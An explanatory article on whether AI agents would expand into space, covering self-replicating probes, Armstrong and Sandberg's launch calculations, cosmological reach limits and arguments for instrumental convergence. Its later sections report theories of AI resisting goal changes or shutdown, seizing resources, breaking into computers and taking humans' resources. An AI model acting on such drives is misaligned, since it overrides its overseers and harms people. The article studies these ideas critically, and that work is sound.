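# Expansion into space by artificial agents, and whether such a goal can be coherently stated

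## What is being asked about AI and space

Expansion into space by artificial agents is the possibility that advanced AI systems, acting for themselves or on someone's behalf, would spread from Earth to other planets, stars and galaxies to use the matter and energy there. Most of the writing on it dates from after 2000, though it draws on older work about self-copying machines and the search for extraterrestrial life. Writers on the subject want to know whether such systems would expand, how far they could get, and whether an aim as large as making the most of the universe means anything definite enough for a machine to pursue.

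Discussions of AI and space often involve two technologies that nobody has built. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds where it lands, then sends the copies on. A Dyson swarm is a large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light.

Discussions of AI and space often run four questions together:

- Could machines spread through space at all?
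- Would they want to?
- Would rivals, or people, let them?
- Does the goal they would be serving make sense?

Answering yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and for the calculation they assumed that humanity badly wanted to do it. They discussed motive only afterwards, using arguments that don't depend on the engineering. They argued that a civilisation contains many groups, some of which will want to spread or to escape from the others, so anyone who thinks advanced civilisations stay at home has to explain why every group does.

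Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, also treats the engineering as solvable but finds the motive puzzling, because the tangible returns arrive millions of years after the launch. Some people answer that a very capable AI would expand into space anyway, since resources help with almost any long-term goal. Olson thinks this unlikely because telling an AI to stay within a small region of space and time ought to be far easier than telling it to make everyone happy. That seems right about writing the instruction, but the argument also depends on designers being able and willing to make the system follow it.

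A machine with every reason to expand into space might still be blocked by the people who run it, competing AI systems, or another civilisation expanding towards it. Its goal might also lack a clear definition. Driving to an address is a well-defined task, but Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that anyone had yet found a goal for the whole universe that was both definable and desirable. Even the goal of having as many paperclips as possible would need to specify what counts as a paperclip and when to count them.

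### Agents and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects. Someone who sees clouds and picks up an umbrella because they expect rain is acting as an agent.

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Suppose a walker gives 10 to staying dry with both hands free, 8 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. Taking it is worth 8 whatever the weather, so she takes it. If the chance of rain falls to 10 per cent, leaving it at home is worth 9, so she leaves it. Decision theorists call this average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, expected utility.

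A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. If a woman saves money for a piano so that she can play, playing is her final goal and the money is instrumental. The money would have served many other final goals just as well. Most arguments that AI systems would seek resources in space treat those resources as instrumental. They assume that the resources would be useful for a system's other goals, and don't require the system to value space for its own sake.

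Goals also differ in how many resources they can use. A collector who wants as many stamps as possible has an open-ended goal, one she can never fully achieve. If she instead wants one complete set of the stamps Iceland issued in 1950, her goal is satiable, meaning that limited resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. More paper and ink would always help with the first goal, but once she has the Icelandic set, even a galaxy full of them would add almost nothing to the second.

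### The paperclip example

The standard example of an open-ended goal, making paperclips, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. It mentions paperclips twice, briefly each time.

The paperclips first appear in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from familiar technology, under the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom gives two examples. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its top goal and feel no urge to rebel. Or its sole goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. The paperclip example has since become famous on its own, so the pairing is easy to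 miss. Bostrom was warning against reading human psychology into machines, whether by expecting them to resent service or to share a human sense of what is worth doing.

He returns to the example when he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a goal system, and the resulting machine starts transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing ...". The machine pursues its goal without malice, but that goal differs from the one its makers intended, and the machine is capable enough for the difference to be catastrophic.

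Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine would have a reason to keep a silly goal, because an agent judges its options by the goals it holds at the time. If its top goal is X, and changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, then X gives it a reason not to change. He limits this argument to systems with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and says that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

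The paperclip maximizer was a thought experiment rather than a forecast. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a later account of it, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they are much less emotionally charged than curing cancer or winning wars. It also emphasizes side effects more than Bostrom did in 2003, describing how the machine destroys humanity by using up resources that people need to live.

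Anyone who took the story as a forecast would have to answer yes to all four questions above, but the 2003 paper covers some of them only briefly. It has little on the means of travel beyond an entry for self-reproducing interstellar probes in a list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it. He developed that line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had reasoned that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might stand to a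 person as an elephant stands to a mouse. If he is right, a paperclip maker could be far cleverer than the people who built it, and want to expand just as much, but still fail to get past them.

### From self-copying machines to AI goals

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first rigorous account of how a machine could copy itself. His posthumous book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), based partly on lectures from December 1949, starts from two conflicting intuitions. Living things produce others like themselves and, over evolutionary time, more elaborate ones. Yet a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. He imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it picked up and joined together, and concluded that each intuition holds on one side of a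 critical size. Below that size, machines can make only simpler machines, while above it (he guessed at millions of parts) construction can become "explosive", with each machine making others more capable than itself. A machine that works from a description of itself also seems to need a description of that description, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of such machines, explains his solution to this problem, which was to use the description twice. One unit follows it as instructions to build the new machine, and another copies it without interpreting it, so that the new machine has its own copy. The design left out fuel and repair, and it had nothing to do with space travel. People often call self-replicating probes "von Neumann probes", but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he ever described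 one.

Space entered the discussion in 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that a growing technical species might come to use nearly all of its star's light, since growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies industry about a trillionfold in 3,000 years. Michael Arbib suggested in 1974 that self-reproducing machines could spread from a home planet in a widening sphere, and wondered what would happen if they mutated. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketched a design with roughly a thousand years between generations. The probe carried a 443-ton "seed" that would grow into a large factory and build new probes, each about as heavy as a supertanker before fuelling. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA summer study, described a more modest scheme, a 100-ton seed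 factory on the Moon. The study team gave a good deal of attention to closure, the requirement that the factory supply every material, part and assembly technique it needs to operate. Von Neumann had avoided this difficulty by assuming that the parts were already available. In the debate about extraterrestrial life, Frank Tipler took the absence of probes as evidence that nobody else is out there, and Carl Sagan and William Newman wrote a rebuttal.

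After 2000, interest shifted towards what goals machines would have. Bostrom introduced his thought experiment about a paperclip-making AI in 2003. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that some of an AI's behaviour is predictable almost regardless of its final goal. Tegmark's summary of these behaviours includes acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and keeping the same goals. Work on the engineering also continued, with Armstrong and Sandberg extending the probe calculations from one galaxy to millions. Bostrom's 2014 book estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10^85 computational operations. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) treats the launch as largely worked out and considers what the probes would do on arrival and how they could send matter and energy home.

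### What each kind of evidence can establish

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. They look for designs that are compatible with known physics and that people could plausibly build one day. They admit that compatibility with physics is much easier to check than plausibility. To judge what people could build, they assume that humans will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature does, and that people can automate any task that anyone can perform. They identify the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets as the design's two weakest points. If their calculations are correct, no known law forbids the project, given those assumptions, but this does not show how likely anyone is to attempt it.

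Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would keep its goal is hard to fault for an agent with a single explicit top goal, but it is unclear how closely any real machine would resemble that agent. Tegmark is doubtful. He notes that people often change their goals as they learn more, and that they use contraceptives even though they understand that evolution shaped them to reproduce.

If expansion into space were easy and common, some sign of it should be visible, so the lack of one limits how many other civilisations have expanded conspicuously. It puts a weaker limit on quiet expansion, which Armstrong and Sandberg think would be only slightly harder. Applying this evidence to machines built on Earth also requires assuming that civilisations elsewhere are much like ours. Dyson was careful when reasoning in the other direction. He used the solar system as a model of what may have happened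 around other stars, but declined to predict that it would happen here.

To study how present AI systems behave, researchers can give a model a task with no natural stopping point and record whether it keeps gathering resources or stops on its own. The result holds for that model under those conditions, and a later system with different training might behave differently. No experiment has yet tested a system capable of launching anything toward another star.

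## Engineering calculations of how far and how fast machines could spread

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate each requirement of the journey separately: a machine that can copy itself, a rocket to stop it at the far end, spare probes to replace those lost in collisions, and a power supply for the launch. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to 762 million galaxies. The arithmetic is easy to follow and mostly holds up, but the result depends almost entirely on a few inputs. One of the least certain is the mass of the machine that has to arrive.

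### The machine that has to arrive

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which lands and copies itself, from the probe, which is everything that leaves the solar system, including the replicator and its rocket. They take 500 tons as a reasonable upper limit for the replicator's mass, because Freitas's 1980 design had a 443-ton seed and relied on cautious assumptions apart from its fusion power and basic AI. At the other extreme, they consider a molecular assembler described by Freitas and Merkle, which would have a mass of about 4 × 10^-18 kilograms but which nobody knows how to build. The two masses differ by a factor of about 10^23.

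To choose a mass in between, they look at living things. The bacterium *E. coli* has a mass of 5 × 10^-16 kilograms and can copy itself. The smallest seeds weigh a millionth of a gram and grow into visible plants, and the smallest acorns, at about a gram, grow into oaks that make more acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would have a harder task than an acorn, since it might have to crawl into the sunlight and would have to extract its materials from rock. They therefore allow it 30 grams, including its AI and its arms. DNA can hold about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, and they estimate that the blueprints and the AI's data would need not much more than a few grams.

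### Slowing down at the other end

Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which drive an object along a barrel with magnets, would accelerate the probe, so it needs no fuel to get going. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the energy the launchers draw ends up in the probe. Stopping is harder because there is no equipment at the destination. A magnetic sail might brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but to be cautious they assume the probe uses a rocket instead.

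For a rocket at these speeds, the equation is

Δv = c × tanh(k × ln(M/m))

Here Δv is the speed the rocket has to lose, c is the speed of light, M is the mass before braking and m is the mass left afterwards. The number k is roughly the engine's exhaust speed as a fraction of c. It equals √(2η − η²), where η is the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy. Because tanh never exceeds 1, Δv stays below c.

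Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, turns 0.375 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy. After a 5 per cent deduction for the engine itself, k is 0.0843. Turning the equation round gives the mass needed to stop from 80 per cent of light speed:

M = m × exp(artanh(0.8) / 0.0843)

The exponent is about 13, so the probe's mass M is roughly 450,000 times the replicator's mass m. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which the paper rounds up to 15.

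Because speed appears in the exponent, small changes in it greatly change the mass required. The same fusion engine could stop the same replicator from 50 per cent of light speed with a 20-kilogram probe, but stopping it from 99 per cent would take more than a billion tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg pair each engine with a speed it can manage. Fission (k = 0.0397) stops the replicator from 50 per cent of light speed with a 31-tonne probe, which they round up to 35 tonnes. An antimatter rocket (k = 0.567) stops it from 99 per cent with a 3.2-kilogram probe, which they round up to 5 kilograms.

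Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their fission engine gets 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from uranium, though they say current reactor designs could get more than 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, the same equation gives a probe of about 3,500 tonnes, roughly a hundred times heavier than at 90 per cent.

Both nuclear fuels would also decay on the way. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million years, so after a flight of seven billion years only a thousandth of the uranium would remain. A probe could carry longer-lived material and make its fuel from it shortly before arrival, but the extra equipment would add mass, and by the rocket equation the probe's total mass, including fuel, would rise by a multiple of that amount.

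### Dust and spare probes

Space between galaxies contains very little dust, but at 99 per cent of light speed a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive anything smaller. The number of probes that have to set out for one to be likely to arrive is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies d is 4.09 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years). They set A at one square centimetre and estimate ρ at 2.79 × 10^-28 grains per cubic centimetre. The three multiply to about 3.5, which makes R a little over 30, and they allow 40 probes per galaxy. The paper gives the distance in megaparsecs at this point, but the unit should be gigaparsecs. Over four megaparsecs the exponent would be almost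 zero, and a single probe would be enough.

If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, the exponent would be ten times larger, and reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take close to 10^15 probes. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that an increase of that size would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

The cross-section has the same effect as the dust, and one square centimetre is very hard to achieve. They expect the probe could be that narrow only when folded up for coasting. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram probe with that cross-section would be a rod 50 metres long, and the 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long. A wider probe would need either far more copies or a shield. They mention a light screen that would fly ahead and break up incoming grains, but leave it out of the calculation. A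 heavy probe might also survive harder knocks than a small one. Even so, their allowance of two fusion probes per galaxy looks much too low for anything shaped like a spacecraft.

### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm built from the planet Mercury would supply the energy for the launch. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Turning half of Mercury's mass into mirrors would provide 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

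Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, and a tenth of that goes into throwing material off the planet, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Turning the material into new collectors and moving them into position takes five years, after which they power more digging.

A rough calculation shows why dismantling Mercury could go so fast. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre of collector receives about nine gigawatts of sunlight, of which 0.3 gigawatts is available for lifting material. That is enough to lift about 33 kilograms a second, or five million tonnes in five years. Half of that material, at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, makes around 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six rounds of 670-fold growth are more than enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong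 and Sandberg's simulation, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass is removed in the last four years.

Slower processing wouldn't change the result much. If each round took fifty years instead of five, the same rough calculation would give a little over two centuries. The result does depend on the loop itself. The simulation tracks energy, mass and processing time, but it relies on the assumption about automation for the diggers, smelters and launchers to multiply as fast as the power supply.

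### Six hours of sunlight

With 762 million galaxies in range and two probes for each, the fusion plan needs 1.52 billion probes. The kinetic energy of an object near light speed is (γ − 1)mc², where γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 80 per cent of light speed γ is 1.667, so a 15-tonne probe carries

0.667 × 15,000 kg × (3 × 10^8 m/s)² ≈ 9 × 10^20 joules

and the whole fleet carries 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The swarm converts a third of that, and the launchers pass on half of what they receive, which leaves a sixth, or 6.3 × 10^25 watts. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

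The other engines would be faster. The table also includes a 1-kilogram probe with no main rocket, which would rely on the expansion of space to slow down. That takes an extremely long time, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest it only for the most distant galaxies.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No main rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
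| Probe mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Greatest distance (billion light years, as measured today) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies in range | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Kinetic energy per probe (joules) | 4.87 × 10^20 | 8.99 × 10^20 | 2.74 × 10^18 | 5.47 × 10^17 |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
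| Launch time, 500-ton replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The paper gives the last probe's kinetic energy as 5.47 × 10^18 joules, which is ten times too high. Its total for the fleet uses the correct value, so the error doesn't affect the launch time. For antimatter, the total also includes 4.49 × 10^17 joules per probe for fuel. This equals the energy contained in 5 kilograms of mass, so it allows for little energy loss in making the antimatter.

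Armstrong and Sandberg propose aiming probes at every galaxy in range from the start, whereas most earlier writers imagined a frontier spreading from star to star. Once a probe is coasting, going farther only takes more time and raises the risk of a collision. They allow for one or two staging points outside the Milky Way, where there is less dust. Each replicator would then build its own swarm and launch probes at the stars around it, so two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every star in range. They also use the same calculation in reverse to count the galaxies from which another civilization's probes could have reached Earth by now.

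### Why the reachable universe has an edge

Space is expanding, and galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together drift apart. Cosmologists describe this with a scale factor, a(t), which is 1 today and grows with time. They often measure distances in a way that factors the growth out. A galaxy's distance by this measure, its comoving distance, stays roughly the same for ever. Light always crosses one light year of space in a year, but as the gaps between galaxies stretch, that covers only 1/a(t) light years of comoving distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, adds up all the progress that light leaving now could ever make:

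greatest reach = c × ∫ dt/a(t), from today onwards without end

In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light will then make half as much progress in each doubling period as in the one before, so its total progress is finite. Ord puts the total at 16.5 billion light years, and no signal or craft leaving Earth now can ever reach a galaxy beyond that. If the expansion were slowing down, the total could grow without limit, and light would eventually reach any galaxy.

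The region within this limit contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those that astronomers could in principle observe today. A craft that maintained half the speed of light would get half as far and reach an eighth of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so the expansion of space also slows them relative to the galaxies around them. Their half-light-speed probe gets 4.0 billion light years instead of 8.2. Ord suggests that a craft could avoid most of this loss by travelling in stages and speeding up again at each one, although it would need fuel or a launcher at every stop.

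Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies is consistent with Armstrong and Sandberg's 4.13 billion. Ord's is higher because he counts the galaxies that light itself could reach and uses a newer estimate of how many galaxies there are, which includes more faint ones.

Most of the matter within reach may be unusable. Ord estimates that 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be impossible to collect. The region from which anything could be brought home is also much smaller, because only the 2 billion or so galaxies within 8.2 billion light years are close enough for light to get there and back. A probe that went further could use what it found but could never send anything home, even a report.

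The limit depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. The standard model treats its density as constant, which means that w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the number of galaxies in reach would still be finite. If w is above −1/3, there would be no limit, though the matter in most places might decay before a craft arrived. If w is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and an expanding civilisation might have far less time.

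### What a year of delay costs

The reachable region shrinks by about one light year in radius every year, and about three galaxies pass out of reach. As a share of the whole, that is one part in 5 billion. Ord gives the loss for longer delays:

| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
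| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain reachable. The proportions are nearly the same for any craft travelling faster than 2 per cent of light speed.

A year's delay loses three galaxies, but Ord argues that for most purposes the loss should be measured as a share of the total. By that measure, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of a successful launch by as much. A civilisation with no competitors could therefore justify spending millions of years on preparation. A competitor that left first would change the calculation, and Sandberg studied that case in a 2018 paper on races to settle the universe.

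Light-speed craft would reach half of the galaxies accessible to them within 30 billion years of launch, and 99 per cent within 100 billion. Stars would still be burning when nearly all the craft arrived. But the craft would have to keep working for millions of years between galaxies, then slow down and build a new settlement.

### How far the assumptions hold

The result depends most on the replicator's mass. In the rocket equation, the probe's mass is a fixed multiple of the replicator's, so increasing the replicator from 30 grams to 500 tons multiplies the energy needed by about 17 million and the time needed to collect it from six hours to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this is still very short on a cosmic scale, and that aiming at clusters of galaxies could cut the energy by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

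Their times for the heavy replicator, however, account only for launch energy, not the fuel supply. They estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of uranium. A fission fleet carrying 500-ton replicators to 116 million galaxies would need about 1.3 × 10^20 kilograms, some 40,000 times that amount. With a payload that heavy, the fission plan would have to cover far fewer galaxies or use another method of braking.

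The figure of 30 grams rests almost entirely on the comparison with seeds. Seeds show that a gram of matter can hold everything needed to start building something large. But an acorn gets water and nutrients from soil and carbon from the air, and it builds an oak. A replicator would have to grow on bare rock in a vacuum, which no known organism does, and then make mirrors, computer chips and coilguns until it had its own Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will learn to copy nature, but that covers only what an acorn can do. The rest depends on their assumption about automation, and neither assumption establishes how much the initial replicator must weigh.

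*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), a survey of what AI-controlled probes would have to do, reports that several NASA-funded studies found that at least a limited kind of self-replicating machine is feasible. A useful one would need a lot of computing power and very sophisticated manufacturing. According to the survey, the main problem for the probe's AI is redesigning the probe to suit the materials it finds, since each planetary system may require different mining and production methods. A seed doesn't have this problem because it grows only in places much like those where its ancestors grew.

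Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada who works on self-replicating machines, is more optimistic about materials. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery points to white dwarf stars that have absorbed the remains of their planetary systems. The debris is mostly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, much like the asteroids near Earth. If rock is similar everywhere, a probe could use a standard set of methods and would need less redesigning. Ellery also argues that most stars in the Milky Way's disc have planets or asteroids with enough metal to mine, and that a probe could build simple nuclear reactors from materials on the Moon.

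Ellery calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity and thinks it may arrive before practical interstellar propulsion, which he expects within about fifty years. Much of his support for the claim about self-replication is his own earlier work, so it is best read as the judgement of a specialist committed to the idea. He discusses proposals for probes a tenth of a millimetre across, and even for ones weighing billionths of a gram, but concludes that large machines are more feasible for people to build, which counts against the 30-gram figure. If he is right, the first replicators would be closer in size to Freitas's design than to an acorn, and the launch times in the bottom row of the table would be more relevant.

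### Where the parts stood in late 2026

Propulsion needs to improve the most. Ord puts the speed needed to leave the Milky Way from Earth's position at about 0.2 per cent of light speed. The fastest spacecraft, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, has reached about a third of that, and only by falling towards the Sun. The slowest probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan travels at 50 per cent of light speed.

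Solar-powered computing in orbit has moved faster, though so far only on a very small scale. In 2025 the company Starcloud flew an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and ran an AI model on it, according to Information Age's *Pings in space*. Google followed with a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on AI computing in space. *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) announced the launch on 1 October 2026. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips. It is meant to test how they cope with the launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). On 30 October, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reported the first AI response from one of the chips, a haiku. The satellite generates up to one kilowatt,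 enough to run one chip at a time for about 20 minutes (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google's Space Satellite Runs AI In Orbit For The First Time*).

Heat is a problem as well as power, because a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Information Age puts the heat from Google's chips at more than 100,000 watts per square metre and the heat a radiator can shed at about 300, so each square metre of chip needs over 300 square metres of radiator.

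Everything larger was still a plan. Google intends to launch two more satellites in 2027. SpaceX has applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* (2026), and in August its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the first launch. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) describes a design that would supply 120 kilowatts of continuous computing power and shed its heat through up to 110 square metres of radiators. That is about 1,100 watts per square metre, more than three times the figure for Suncatcher. Radiators that run hotter or use both faces could shed that much heat, but this design hasn't flown.

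Cost is another obstacle. Industry experts quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit* (2026) doubt that orbital data centres are practical while launches remain scarce and expensive. Both companies are counting on SpaceX's reusable Starship rocket, which is still in development. Inc. Russia reports that Suncatcher's researchers estimate Starship would need about 1,800 flights for experience to bring the price down far enough.

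Even the full million satellites, at 120 kilowatts each, would supply only 120 gigawatts, which is tiny beside the output of a Dyson swarm. They would take about 360 billion years to collect the 1.37 × 10^30 joules that Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion fleet needs. The gap is so large because people would build every satellite on Earth and launch it by rocket, so the satellites already in orbit wouldn't help build more. The Mercury plan gets from one square kilometre to a whole swarm in three decades only because its collectors power the construction of more collectors.

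Machines that copy part of themselves already exist. RepRap, an open-source project that began in 2005, produced 3D printers that print many of their own plastic parts. People still have to buy the motors and electronics, supply the plastic and assemble the machine. A replicator on Mercury or an asteroid would have to make all its parts and materials from ore and assemble the copy itself, which no machine has yet done.

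## Which goals give an agent reason to expand

Even if machines could reach other galaxies, an agent would need a reason to send them. The usual argument that almost any agent would have one comes from Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and from Nick Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless something explicitly counteracted them. His standard example is a robot that only wants to win games of chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he notes that more computing power would help such a robot, as would money for chess books and tutors. It would therefore have a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its goal would count against doing so. He then argues briefly that, because most resources are in space, these systems would want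 to explore it and to reach each region first.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that a few instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

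Put together, their argument for expansion runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI system will choose its actions by how well it expects them to serve its final goal.
2. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, since an agent can turn them into computers, factories, living things, backups or defences.
3. So for almost any final goal, an agent with more resources can expect to do better.
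4. Most of the matter and energy within reach lies beyond Earth.
5. Once an agent can build a self-replicating probe, a single successful launch is enough to start collecting those resources, so they cost very little.
6. No rival can stop the agent, and its goal gives it no strong reason to hold back.
7. Therefore an agent with almost any final goal would expand into space.

Because probes would take few resources to build and send, the argument for expansion extends to goals that look purely local. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could still use distant resources to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to strengthen the planet's defences. Each addition would help less than the one before, but if each also took fewer resources, the agent might never have a reason to stop.

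Bostrom applies the conclusion only to an agent with no serious rivals. Expansion might require too many resources for an agent with poor technology, and an agent that started late might find that others had already taken everything. He also allows that an agent might value abstaining from some technology for its own sake.

The opening premise, that advanced systems will act like expected-utility maximisers, is less secure than it looks. Omohundro defends it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) with the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The agent would waste time and energy driving in circles, and others could exploit it, so he expects a self-improving system to remove such faults. A similar argument holds that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can be exploited through bets. Bostrom replies that the agent loses little from the inconsistency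 if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it.

### Two attempts at a proof

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and decides how to divide its resources among them. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent gives the final state of each region a number, and its utility is the sum:

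U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

If the agent doesn't care about a region, the model assigns that region the same value whatever happens there. The model can represent space travel by including regions that the agent can't affect until it has gathered and used the resources needed to reach them.

The theorems are about what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, which is a course of action in one region that gives back whatever resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels do. If an agent doesn't care about a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. A strategy that leaves the region alone gives up a better result elsewhere and gains nothing the agent values in return. By another theorem, an agent that cares a little about the region still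 takes the resources if they would improve things elsewhere by more than Δ, the most it could lose in the region.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells. Each cell holds a 1, a 0 or an X, which marks a burnt-out cell. Burning a 1 or a 0 yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 takes one unit. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1011, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the other regions, which contain four 0s. It burns all four of the people's cells and uses the energy to change those 0s to 1s, though the people may have cared a great deal about the pattern 1011. If the agent also wanted 1s in their region, it would still change or burn nearly every 0 there, so the pattern would be unlikely to survive.

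An agent that can mine the asteroids can also mine Earth. This undermines a common reassurance, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to Tipler, that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. To show that an agent would leave Earth alone, one would have to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources as well.

The proofs are simple and correct, but they rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the universe contains cheap lunches, which has to be shown separately. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury would be one if the engineering works. They also assume that the agent finds the best strategy without error and judges everything by the final state, so a star that yields resources in a billion years is worth as much to it as one that yields them tomorrow.

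Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, instead counted goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could expect to do, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best total reward available from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power concerns the future. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

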